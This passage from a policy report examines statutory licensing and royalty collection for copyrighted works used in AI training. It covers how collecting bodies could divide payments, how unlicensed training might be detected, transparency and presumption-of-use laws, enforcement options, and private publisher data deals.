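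Some of the newer royalties also remain undistributed. The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* put the backlog at $614.9 million in February 2026. About $328 million was for recordings that the collective could not match to any song, and $261 million for registered songs with unclaimed shares. Ownership disputes and other legal problems held up the remaining $26 million.

The collective must hold missing writers' unclaimed royalties for at least three years. It will then divide them among the owners it has identified, in proportion to their market share, and hopes to begin in 2027. Publishers have ten of the fourteen votes on the collective's board, so they control the search for missing writers and would benefit if it failed. The collective does look for these writers, though, and in 2025 it enrolled more than 220 of them and paid them nearly $4 million, an average of about $18,000 each.

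The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) renewed the collective's appointment in June. It also recommended that the collective change how it discloses its match rates and be more open about its investments, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation*.

An AI licence would produce far more money that can't be matched to an author, since many web pages don't name one. If a legislature gave this money to public AI developers, they would gain whenever an author couldn't be found. It would be safer to spend some of it on finding authors and the rest on grants for writers and artists.

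### Publishers, authors and top earners

Even when a collecting body finds the right owner, the author may receive only part of the payment. American songwriters and publishers often agree to split performance royalties equally. Congress required publishers to pass on at least half of unclaimed streaming royalties to their songwriters. For webcasting, section 114 gives 50% to the record company, 45% to the featured performers, and 5% to session musicians and backing singers.

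Writers and publishers have fought over similar shares. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2016 that VG Wort, the society for writers and publishers, could not give publishers a flat share of money that the law reserved for authors. Parliament later let publishers receive a share again, with at least two-thirds going to authors unless the society decides otherwise. The *Bartz* settlement with Anthropic split payments equally by default for most trade books. A statute on AI training should set the authors' share too, or journalists might receive nothing, as the Dutch authors' union feared with GPT-NL.

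A few authors tend to earn most of the money. In a 2007 survey of British and German writers, Martin Kretschmer and Philip Hardwick found that the top tenth of British authors earned more than half of the total income, while the bottom half earned less than a tenth. Royalties based on popularity would follow the same pattern. Britain's scheme for paying authors when libraries lend their books limits this by capping each author's payment at £6,600 a year.

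### Dividing the money without a play count

A collecting body needs a way to divide the royalties that does not depend on counting uses. A streaming service can count how often people play a song, but a language model draws on all its training at once when it writes an answer, and no record shows which novels or articles it used.

Equal shares are the simplest way to distribute the money. Suppose a statutory licence raises $2 billion a year, close to the annual royalties in Peukert's model, and the body divides it equally among all the works whose owners it can identify. The table shows the payment per work, assuming that administrative costs come out of the pool. The second row uses the Mechanical Licensing Collective's fee ratio.

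| Administration | 20 million works | 40 million works | 80 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| 4.26% | $95.74 | $47.87 | $23.94 |
| 10% | $90.00 | $45.00 | $22.50 |
| 30% | $70.00 | $35.00 | $17.50 |

The number of works affects what each work earns more than the overhead does, but the overhead depends on how many people own the works. Suppose it costs $20 to check one owner's identity and bank details. If two million people own the 40 million works, the checks cost $40 million, or 2% of the pool. If every work has a different owner, they cost $800 million, or 40%, and each work earns only $30. With a billion separately owned works, the checks would cost ten times the pool. A body could therefore pay publishers with large catalogues cheaply, but it could not afford to pay every blogger.

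Paying the same amount for every work also produces odd results. At $50 a work, a columnist with 3,000 articles would receive $150,000 a year, and a novelist who had spent five years on her only book would receive $50. Someone who registered 100,000 machine-written booklets could collect almost $5 million.

Paying by length would be fairer to the novelist. If the 40 million works contained two trillion tokens, each thousand tokens would earn $1. A novel of 130,000 tokens would then earn $130, and 3,000 columns of 1,000 tokens would earn $3,000. Developers already count tokens, so they could supply the figures. But a poet would receive a few cents for a poem, and anyone could earn more by padding. The body would need to remove duplicates, reject machine-written text and cap what any one author could receive. It would also need a different measure for music and photographs.

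In principle, it would be most accurate to pay each work according to its influence on the model's answers. A developer could train the model once with a novel and once without it, then compare the results, but doing this for 40 million works would take 40 million extra training runs. Researchers can estimate the difference with a formula called an influence function:

influence ≈ g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(work)

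Here g(work) is the direction in which training on the work pushes the model's weights, and g(answer) is the direction that would make a given answer more likely. If the two directions agree, the work probably helped produce the answer. H describes how sharply the model's training error changes as the weights move, and the formula uses it to put changes in different weights on a common scale.

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximation of this formula to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that a text's influence fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of its key phrases. A historian's royalty could therefore depend on whether she wrote "the first president was George Washington" or "George Washington was the first president".

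Works that can replace each other also pose a problem. Suppose two newspapers report the same fact, and an answer worth $10 needs only one of them. Removing either newspaper changes nothing, so a method that measures the effect of removing one work would pay nothing for either. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by adding the works in every possible order and averaging what each contributes when it is added. The first newspaper added contributes $10 and the second nothing, so each averages $5. But even 20 works can be added in more than two quintillion orders, so a collecting body could only estimate the result from a sample.

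The influence of a whole category is much easier to measure. Norway's Mímir project did this by training models with and without newspapers, non-fiction and fiction. A collecting body could commission similar experiments every few years to divide the pool among categories, then allocate each category's share by volume. Public developers that publish their data and weights would be well suited to help with this research. Novelists might object to the results, because adding fiction seemed to make the Norwegian models worse.

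Finally, the money could go to cultural funds instead of individual works, as Senftleben proposes for his levy. France already combines the two by requiring its collecting societies to spend a quarter of the private copying levy on new work, live performance and training for artists. A quarter of the $2 billion pool would pay for 25,000 grants of $20,000, while the payment per work would fall from $50 to $37.50. A grant could support a writer for months, but it would go to writers a committee chose, not necessarily to those whose books a developer had used.

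For text, paying authors by volume, with a cap for each author and a modest fund for grants, looks most workable. Payments would only roughly reflect the value of each author's work, but more of the money would be left for authors than if every work had to be valued in detail.

### India's collecting body

India's planned Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training would be a non-profit formed by associations of rightsholders and designated by the government, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. Its members would be organisations, one for each class of works, such as music or literature. BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training* adds that each member would run an online database in which any owner could register, whether or not they belonged to the organisation. Developers would pay the Collective, which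 would pass the money to its member organisations to pay the registered owners.

The plan leaves open how to divide the money within a class. In *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, Aggarwal (2026) cites a suggestion that the central body might sort works into high, medium and low value, using evidence such as market share and viewing figures. She warns that well-organised media industries would use this sorting to obtain higher rates.

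If ₹100 million were divided equally among 100,000 registered works, each would earn ₹1,000. Now suppose 5% of the works are classed as high-value and count ten times as much as low-value ones, while 25% are classed as medium-value and count three times as much. A high-value work would earn about ₹5,130, a medium one ₹1,540 and a low one ₹510. Most authors would lose about half their payment because of a measure that does not show whether a model learned anything from their work.

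The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law & Regulation objects to both methods in its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, because it expects equal shares to be too small to encourage anyone to write and valuations to be subjective and possibly biased. It also doubts that the member organisations could verify authorship and remove duplicates at this scale. The Takshashila Institution calls it practically impossible to check the identity and bank details of the owners of billions of pieces of data. Paying only registered owners, as DPIIT's committee proposed, would make the checks easier, but only because most authors on the open web would probably never register.

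The plan would also give one organisation control of each class, much as ASCAP controlled American music in 1941. The organisation could not refuse developers or set the price, but it could still favour its largest members when sharing out the money, one of the complaints against ASCAP. A 1960 amendment to the American decree regulated how ASCAP surveyed the use of its music and made it set up a board to hear members' disputes. India's statute should include similar rules, especially for owners who register without joining.

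### The first voluntary licences

Some collecting societies have begun to license AI training without waiting for a statute. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) reports that STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and publishers, launched a music licence in September 2025. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose customers make AI versions of songs. STIM requires licensees to use software that tries to trace the model's output back to the songs it draws on. Such tracing is more practical for a specialised music service with a known catalogue than for a general language model.

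The Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses British books, journals and magazines, has announced a licence for training generative AI. The Copyright Clearance Center has introduced one in the United States. The center had already added AI rights to the annual licences it sells to businesses, but those rights cover only internal use, so they would not let a public AI developer release a model to everyone.

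Collecting societies have published little about how many developers have signed their licences. A 2025 questionnaire by the Council of the EU found that collective licensing for AI training "remains rare in the EU". Large developers have preferred direct deals with major rights owners, and signed at least 79 worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to a British Film Institute study that Wolters Kluwer cites.

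Roy Kaufman, an executive at the Copyright Clearance Center, defends voluntary licensing in a volume with colleagues. He argues that training needs authors' consent and that compulsory licences belong only where a market has failed. He also argues that high-quality published texts make better models than whatever a crawler finds, particularly for uses such as drug research. His employer sells the licences he recommends, but his point about quality fits the Dutch and Norwegian evidence that a small archive can be worth more to a public developer than its size suggests.

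Wolters Kluwer notes that small and independent creators are the least likely to have the time or knowledge to join a voluntary scheme. A university could use a voluntary licence to add journals or magazines to its data, but it would still need another legal basis for using most of the web. Because so few developers sign up, the societies also have little revenue to attract more authors.

### What a public builder would gain and report

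A single collecting body would replace thousands of negotiations with one application and one payment. If the statute treated payment to that body as payment to every owner, a university would not have to worry about authors it had failed to find, and the body would be responsible for finding them.

Its records could have other uses. Anyone can download the Mechanical Licensing Collective's ownership data for $100 for the first month and $25 a month after that. A similar database of books and articles would help a university find works that were out of copyright or openly licensed, and contact owners for rights the statutory licence did not cover, such as publishing a whole archive.

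In return, the builder would have to report what it had used. For each book or journal, it could give the standard identifying number, the number of tokens, and where it got the copy. For web pages, it would be more realistic to list the sites and the number of tokens from each. The builder would also give the training date and any revenue from the model. It would file one report for each model and update the revenue every year, whereas a streaming service has to report every month.

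The Cyril Shroff Centre warns that developers could not separate protected works from everything else in their data. The collecting body would be better placed to do this, so developers should not have to. A public developer that already publishes its dataset could send the body a copy or a link. One that could not publish its data might send the body a confidential report, so that owners got paid without competitors seeing the full list of works.

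The law would also need to divide the body's running costs sensibly. If the 63 services that held the American blanket licence in March 2026 had split the collective's $40.2 million charge for 2025 equally, each would have owed about $640,000. A yearly charge of that size would be roughly 4% of GPT-NL's starting budget, before any royalty. Charging developers in proportion to their revenue would avoid this. A university that gave its model away would then pay nothing for administration, and its report would still help the body find authors whose works companies had also used.

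## Detecting unlicensed training and enforcing payment

A collecting body can distribute only the royalties that developers pay. A developer that secretly trains without a licence avoids the royalty, as well as the disclosures and safety tests that come with the licence. If frontier developers could do this at little risk, the scheme would mainly burden the developers that complied. Universities and public agencies would nearly always comply, so a scheme meant to favour them could leave them further behind.

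An enforcer has less to detect under a blanket licence priced on revenue than under a charge per work. It needs to know only that a company trained on any protected works and how much the company earned, rather than which works went into each model.

### Testing the model

A language model usually assigns higher probabilities to text it trained on. An investigator can measure how probable a model finds a novel, then compare the result with a second model that never trained on the book:

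score = log P(text, suspect model) − log P(text, comparison model)

The comparison matters because a novel full of clichés is easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on it. Researchers call this kind of test membership inference. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that it can't prove in court that a model was trained on a text, because measuring the test's false positive rate requires a copy of the same model trained without that text.

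In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm have now tested the method with such a copy. They repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair went into the training data. They compared the resulting model with the institute's own version, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents.

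A document the model had trained on once scored higher than an unused document about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But an accuser needs few false positives. When the threshold was set so that only 1% of unused documents were wrongly flagged, the test identified just 3.8% of the used ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document identified 31.4%. Tests without a comparison model did little better than guessing.

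Suppose a collecting body tests 1,000 books, of which a developer used 100. At the 3.8% detection rate, it would correctly identify about four of those 100 and wrongly accuse the developer of using nine of the other 900.

Related texts cause false alarms too. Scientific papers that the KTH team had kept out of training became more probable because the model had trained on similar papers. This increase was larger than the additional increase from training on a paper itself. A model could therefore predict a historian's article suspiciously well even if the developer had used only her colleagues' work.

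The test is much better at detecting whole collections. With thirteen matched pairs, it had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This suits a blanket licence, because the collecting body only has to show that an unlicensed developer used its members' works, not which ones. A newspaper could prepare by holding back a few dozen finished articles to compare with similar ones it published.

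However, 13 pairs are enough only with an almost ideal comparison model. An investigator who retrained a comparison model from the developer's published recipe would need 14 pairs, and one who had only an earlier version of the model would need 87. Frontier developers rarely publish the recipe or earlier versions. The experiment also covered only one small model. Larger models generally memorise more, so the error rates may differ for a frontier model.

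A developer can weaken these tests by rewording texts before training on them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) used other models to paraphrase documents, then trained a model with 3 billion weights on the paraphrases. Nine published tests became much less reliable, though the model still learned the content. Some developers already use models to rewrite web pages into better training data, so they can weaken the tests without intending to hide their sources.

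Other researchers are more optimistic. *As If We've Met Before* (2025) presents a method called COPYCHECK, which treats a model's uncertainty about a file as a reliable sign of whether the model was trained on that file. Before relying on any such method, a court should ask where its developers got the texts the model was not trained on. Many earlier studies used texts written after the model's training date, so a test could succeed by recognising newer subjects, without detecting whether the model had trained on a text. Banaei and colleagues point to work in which simple programs with no access to the model beat the published tests on such data.

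### Memorised and planted passages

Extraction gives much stronger evidence. An investigator supplies the beginning of a passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. A long exact match is almost impossible by chance, so false accusations are rare. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book. But most models had memorised far less of most of the books tested.

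Extraction therefore works best for famous authors, who are also most likely to get a private deal. Even then, a model's reciting a famous passage would not prove that the developer copied the book, because the model may have learned the passage from quotations on other websites. Companies can also filter a model's output to stop it reciting memorised text. GEMA won in Munich with evidence of memorised song lyrics, but ANI failed to get an injunction in Delhi partly because the judge found no initial evidence that ChatGPT had memorised its reports, according to Chambers and Partners.

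An owner can also prepare evidence in advance. She generates 1,000 random sentences, hides one on her website and keeps the other 999 secret. She then checks whether a model assigns the published sentence a higher probability than any of the others. A model that was not trained on the sentence would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it first. Unlike ordinary tests of whether a text was in the training data, this one has a known false-positive rate.

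Getting the model to memorise the sentence is difficult. In 2024, researchers at Imperial College London planted such "copyright traps" in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Medium-length sentences repeated 100 times were undetectable. Longer ones became detectable after 1,000 repetitions, though not reliably enough to settle every case. The KTH team needed only four to eight repetitions to identify most scientific papers, but these were whole documents, and the team had an ideal comparison model. Developers also remove duplicates before training, which would delete many traps. A large publisher could vary the text and scatter it across thousands of pages, which a novelist with one website couldn't do.

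### Training records and disclosure laws

A developer's own records are the best evidence of what it trained on. As Ertan and colleagues point out, the court in *Bartz* relied on documents and Anthropic's admissions, not on any analysis of its models. But a copyright owner usually has to sue before she can see such records, and she needs some evidence to sue.

A licence could require developers, before training, to list their sources and deposit a digital fingerprint of the dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents but would stop a developer from substituting a cleaner dataset later. Because it would not prove that the developer trained on that dataset, an inspector could also repeat a few short, randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that the model's weights change as they do in the developer's saved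 copies, a method that Dami Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023. The inspector would need access to the developer's data and chips.

Existing laws require far less disclosure. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data that names the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text they supplied. Small companies have to name only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper will probably be on the list, but a novelist can't tell from it whether the developer used her book. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that publish no summary or an inadequate one.

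California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must publish a general description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether any of the material is under copyright, and whether they bought or licensed it. They don't have to list individual works, so a description such as "copyrighted web pages" would tell an owner little about whether her work was used. The law also sets no penalty of its own.

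Rightsholders told a British parliamentary committee that they want to know which works developers used and how. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) describes the committee's suggested compromise, in which developers would give detailed records to a regulator in confidence and rightsholders would ask the regulator whether their works appeared in them. This would protect trade secrets and spare small authors the cost of a lawsuit. It would also help a collecting body, which needs the same records to divide the money. But the regulator would depend on developers keeping honest records, so it would need the power to inspect them.

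The UK government has not adopted the idea. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that more transparency would help copyright owners assert their rights, but proposes to develop good practice with industry and watch how other countries' rules work.

### Presuming that a work was used

A legislature can instead make the developer prove that it did not use a work. The French Senate unanimously passed such a bill, proposed by Senator Laure Darcos, on 8 April 2026. Under the committee text in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), the owner must first produce some indication that use was plausible, based on the system's development, deployment or output. The court then presumes that the developer used the work unless the developer proves otherwise. The rule would apply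 only in civil cases, including those already under way.

This would make the weak evidence from membership tests more useful. A score that could never prove a case might still make it plausible that the developer used the work, and the developer would then have to open its records. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), an editorial in a French legal journal, defends the shift, arguing that secrecy about training data otherwise leaves owners without any real remedy.

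The Journal du Net opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) objects that no developer can prove a negative, and that the rule would multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. The first objection is too strong, because a developer with complete records can search them. But it has some force for a start-up that built on another company's model and has never seen the training data. According to Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026), technology companies also warned that some models might leave France, but did not name any.

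The bill is not yet law. The National Assembly's culture committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos : l'amendement de compromis voté en commission*). The next day, the full Assembly ran out of time before reaching the bill (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*).

Two other amendments show how a presumption could work alongside a licence. The deputy Éric Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N°AC9*, proposed exempting developers from the presumption if they met the AI Act's transparency duties, but the committee rejected this. Because the EU summary reveals so little, this exemption would have removed most of the bill's effect. Maillard (2026), in *Amendement N° 26*, proposed an exemption for developers that had signed an agreement with organisations representing rightsholders. A statutory licence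 could similarly lift the presumption for developers that joined and reported their data, while keeping it for those that stayed out.

This could change a frontier developer's decision. In the earlier example, the developer preferred a lawsuit to the licence when its chance of liability was 20%, but would switch at about 23%. A presumption that raised the chance to 25% would therefore be enough to make it choose the licence. The presumption would not help where training is already lawful, because proving that a developer used a book does not make it liable if the law permits the use.

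The European Parliament wants a similar rule for the whole EU. Its rapporteur, Axel Voss, first proposed a presumption that developers could not rebut if they failed to meet transparency duties. In a March 2026 resolution, Parliament called instead for one they could rebut. It would apply only where a developer had not fully complied with those duties, according to Baker Botts' *EU Committee on Legal Affairs Issues Report on Generative AI and Copyright*. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*), but only the Commission can propose the law.

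### Underpayment in music

The music industry has long dealt with statutory licensees that pay too little. Some hide their use, but many of the largest disputes involve companies that use the music openly, file reports and argue about how much they owe.

Sirius XM, the American satellite radio company, pays a share of its revenue in royalties for recordings. SoundExchange alleged that Sirius XM had reduced the revenue subject to royalties by bundling satellite radio with streaming, and said that outside auditors had confirmed the underpayment, according to Radio Ink's *Judge Strips SoundExchange of Legal Power to Enforce Royalties*. SoundExchange had also sued the company over its calculations in 2013, and Sirius XM settled in 2018 for $150 million.

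Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald dismissed the second suit in August 2025 without deciding whether Sirius XM owed anything. She ruled that section 114 makes SoundExchange responsible for administering the royalties but gives it no right to sue for them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *District Court Finds SoundExchange Lacks Standing to Sue for Unpaid Royalties* (2025). Buchwald reasoned that Congress knew how to grant that right, because it had expressly granted it to the Mechanical Licensing Collective in section 115. SoundExchange pointed to an earlier case it had brought against the background-music company Muzak, but Loeb & Loeb's *SoundExchange Inc v Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2025) explains that nobody had challenged its right to sue in that case.

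SoundExchange appealed in September 2025, calling the ruling a flawed interpretation of the statute, according to Complete Music Update's *SoundExchange appeals ruling that says it can’t file lawsuits* (2025). The appeals court appears not to have ruled yet. SoundExchange can still negotiate, monitor and audit, as *SoundExchange v. Sirius XM* notes, but an audit does little to enforce payment if SoundExchange can't sue over what it finds. Performers would have to sue individually, over sums that might not cover even their initial legal fees. A statute for AI training could prevent this with one sentence giving the collecting body the right to sue.

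The Mechanical Licensing Collective has the right to sue, but this has not guaranteed success. In 2024 it sued Spotify, which had added audiobooks to its $10.99 subscription and begun treating it as a bundle. Only part of a bundle's price counts towards song royalties. With audiobooks valued at $9.99 on their own, the music's share of the $10.99 fell to 10.99 / (10.99 + 9.99), or about 52%. A judge dismissed the suit in January 2025, finding that the regulations allowed Spotify to treat the subscription as a bundle, but later let the collective file an amended complaint. The collective also sued Pandora, claiming that it owed royalties that a radio-style service does not, because its free tier let listeners choose songs. In February 2026, Pandora was still filing briefs on how sections 114 and 115 apply to its service (Pandora, 2026).

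Disputes over the meaning of a single payment term can take years to settle. SoundExchange and Music Choice, which supplies background music to businesses, disagree over which revenue counts as "gross proceeds". Music Choice wanted to exclude income that also came from its subscription services, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Music Choice v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2026). The trial court asked the Copyright Royalty Board for its interpretation, which Music Choice then challenged. In August 2026 the appeals court held that it had no jurisdiction because the Board's interpretation was not binding, and left the trial judge to decide how much weight to give that interpretation, as Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2026) reports.

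AI companies sell far more complicated bundles than Spotify's. A statute should say how to divide a bundle's price and which body's interpretation binds everyone. It should also require interest on late payments, so that a company gains nothing by arguing for five years. A university that gives its model away has no revenue to understate, but it is at a disadvantage if rivals can underpay while its own staff prepare honest reports.

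### Fines and exclusion

To deter evasion, a penalty has to exceed the cost of complying divided by the chance of getting caught. A company that earns $10 billion a year and owes a 1% royalty saves $100 million by hiding its training. If it has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $500 million. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $300 million, an expected cost of only $60 million. Lawmakers would do better to raise the chance of detection than the fine, because courts dislike enormous fines and a small developer would go bankrupt before paying one.

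Excluding unlicensed developers from public contracts is cheaper to enforce than damages. A ministry buying an AI service could ask for a licence certificate with the other paperwork, and no court would have to calculate the amount owed. But exclusion would do little to deter a company with few government customers.

Barring a company from the whole market is a much stronger threat, but it is harder to carry out once hospitals and businesses rely on the company's models. Italy's data protection authority did something similar in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, then restored it with new privacy notices and controls. The case suggests that a regulator can win inexpensive changes this way, but a company might not give in so quickly over a royalty of hundreds of millions of dollars.

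### Training abroad

The copyright law of the country where a copy is made generally governs the copying. If a company copies books and trains a model on rented chips in Japan, a British author will struggle to sue it in London over the training, even if every customer is British. The company can then easily move the finished model. At two bytes per weight, the largest Apertus model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap portable drive.

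The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes image generators, in Britain. Getty dropped its claim over training in June 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had happened there. It argued instead that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument in November because the weights did not store the pictures, but gave Getty permission to appeal.

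Jurisdiction over a foreign company does not solve this. The Delhi High Court accepted that it could hear ANI's case even though OpenAI trained its models elsewhere, but a court that can hear a claim may still find no infringement under its own law.

The UK government expects most training to take place in countries with the most permissive rules, so it is uncertain how much any British reform would change. Chips, staff and electricity also affect where companies train, so a modest royalty might not drive out a developer that was already in Britain. But Britain has little large-scale training to lose, and a royalty would give frontier developers another reason to choose a site elsewhere. Public developers can't easily train abroad. A Dutch university using a national supercomputer, for example, has to train in the Netherlands, under Dutch law. A royalty on training would therefore fall most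 heavily on public developers like this one, because they are the least able to move.

### Charging at the point of sale

A country can avoid most of this by charging for AI services sold to its residents, wherever the company trained the model. Governments already tax other foreign services this way. The EU makes overseas sellers of digital services collect value-added tax at the customer's local rate, and Britain has charged large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces 2% of their British revenue since 2020. A tax authority can check sales against card payments and customers' accounts, which is much easier than finding out how a company trained a model in a distant data centre.

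A charge on local sales also avoids the overlap in India's plan, under which several countries could each claim a share of the same global revenue. But it raises less money. The company with $10 billion in worldwide revenue would owe India $100 million at 1% of global revenue, but only $2 million at 1% of local sales if Indian customers supplied 2% of its revenue. Small countries would raise very little for their own writers.

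Open Future argues that a levy on deployed services would also make detailed disclosure less important for copyright, because nobody would need an itemised list of works to calculate the levy. Owners would still need some records if the body paid them by volume, but the developer could no longer reduce its bill by hiding those records.

Foreign governments may resist. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A royalty paid to authors is easier to defend than a tax the treasury keeps, but most of the companies paying it would still be American. A company's threat to leave the market is less convincing, since avoiding a 1% charge this way would mean losing the other 99% of its local revenue.

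The larger weakness is that a developer that trained in secret avoids the licence's safety testing and disclosure. If every service pays the same charge, that developer pays no more than one that took the licence. The seller would therefore need to show a safety certificate as well as pay. A country could impose both requirements without a licence, so the licence would be needed only to make it lawful to copy the works domestically. Public developers need that permission most, because they train domestically.

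### Why public builders are easiest to police

An open dataset makes most of these detection methods unnecessary. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues had to check that OLMo 2 had never trained on the documents they planned to insert. They searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the Allen Institute's published training data for matching passages of at least 40 words, and removed 156 documents that overlapped. An author could search the same data for passages from her novel. A search can miss a reworded passage, but its result is far clearer than a score from a closed model. The institute also publishes its training recipe, so the statistical tests also work best on its models.

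Owners can most easily find infringement by the developers that disclose the most about their training data, even when secretive companies have copied far more. The photographer who sued LAION could find his picture because LAION publishes its list of images. Books3 disappeared from its main public host in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained, but companies that had already downloaded it kept their copies.

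A licence should reverse this incentive. A public developer that publishes its data could get 60 days to correct a mistake or pay a missing royalty before anyone could sue, while a developer that concealed its sources would face the presumption of use and a penalty several times the unpaid amount. If the public developer can't lawfully publish the texts, it could deposit them with a national library, which would search them on behalf of authors. The collecting body should also focus its audits on developers that have high revenue and disclose little. Otherwise its staff will spend their time auditing universities, because their records are complete and easy to read.

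## Effects on concentration among frontier developers

Frontier developers already pay for some of their training data, although no statute requires it, so a statutory licence would enter a market with existing prices and customers. Its effect on competition depends partly on whether private deals now keep smaller developers out.

### Private data deals

The table lists the main reported payments to news and magazine publishers and to Reddit. Most of the figures come from Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker that compiles reports from the Wall Street Journal and other outlets. The Dotdash Meredith figure is from *The Economics of AI Training Data* by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), which also lists payments to the academic publishers Wiley ($23 million) and Taylor & Francis (about $10 million). The companies have not confirmed most of these sums.

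| Owner | Developer | Reported payment | Other licensees include |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | Meta, Apple |
| News Corp | Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | OpenAI, Apple |
| Reddit | Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | OpenAI |
| New York Times | Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | None listed |
| Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) | OpenAI, 2024 | At least $16 million a year | Meta, Microsoft |
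| Axel Springer | OpenAI, 2023 | About $13 million a year for three years | ProRata |
| Financial Times | OpenAI, 2024 | $5–10 million a year | Google, ProRata |
| Times of India's publisher | OpenAI, 2026 | About $5 million a year | Google |

News Corp, which already had a deal with OpenAI, now also lets Meta train on its archives, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*, and the Associated Press has licensed both OpenAI and Google. These later contracts contradict earlier descriptions of the two publishers' deals as exclusive. In 2025 the legal scholar García described the deals with News Corp, Reddit, the Associated Press and the New York Times as exclusive, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas classed the deal between News Corp and OpenAI the same way.

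The Times' contract with Amazon is harder to classify. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reported that it covers model training. No other developer is known to have a similar contract, but it may still not be exclusive. Some of the second licences in the table cover only live answers to users' questions, so an owner could still have sold exclusive training rights to its first customer. Most of the contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

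Price is a more obvious barrier than exclusivity. Microsoft pays $5,000 for each HarperCollins book it licenses, split equally between the publisher and author. That is more than the roughly $3,000 a book Anthropic paid in the *Bartz* piracy settlement. At $5,000 each, 10,000 books would cost $50 million, more than OpenEuroLLM's entire budget.

OpenAI is by far the most frequent buyer in public licensing deals. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) counts 73 such deals, of which OpenAI signed 24 and Google six. Only 16 of the 73 disclosed an amount, and only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who created the material. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counted 91 deals by June 2026, and OpenAI again had 24, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. A former Meta negotiator told the newsletter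 that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. If so, the public deals may underrepresent small developers, which have less reason to issue press releases.

Large publishers dominate among sellers. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes local newspapers, indigenous media and publishers in languages other than English as effectively absent. That description was slightly too strong even then, and the market has since widened. In March the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, let about 2,200 publishers opt into a deal with the AI company Bria, and by October Google was paying more than 400 publications through a pilot scheme. Media and the Machine reports that even Shutterstock, the most active seller, has only seven of the 91 deals, so smaller owners may still have some bargaining power.

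Bria and the search start-up ProRata also show how a small developer can license text without much cash. Both promise publishers half of the relevant revenue, as GPT-NL does. This avoids an upfront bill but takes a far larger share of each sale than any statutory royalty a government is likely to set.

### Do these deals shut out smaller developers?

Large developers have paid publishers for material that they also claim they may use for free. The law professors Lemley and Noti-Victor suspect that these deals help large developers keep out competitors. American courts weighing fair use may consider whether a market exists for licensing the work. Each new deal is evidence of such a market, so it weakens the fair use defence for every developer. If the defence fails, a large company can afford to pay for licences, but a start-up may not be able to. Lemley and Noti-Victor call this "anticompetitive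 acquiescence". They cite the example of music streaming services, which went almost a decade without objecting to an arguably duplicative royalty before Congress made it compulsory in 2018.

OpenAI's conduct in India is consistent with this theory. It signed contracts with two newspaper groups in September 2026, two months after the Delhi High Court provisionally found its training lawful. But the news agency ANI was appealing that ruling, and OpenAI may have wanted current news for ChatGPT more than training data. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI, which would benefit if judges ignored such deals, as he recommends.

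Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, replies that a precedent hurts a small company only if someone sues it. Suing a four-person start-up costs about as much as suing OpenAI, but the start-up would go bankrupt before it paid. She cites research on companies that buy patents to sue over them, which found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's cash roughly doubled its chance of being their target. Most defendants in the large generative AI cases are also rich.

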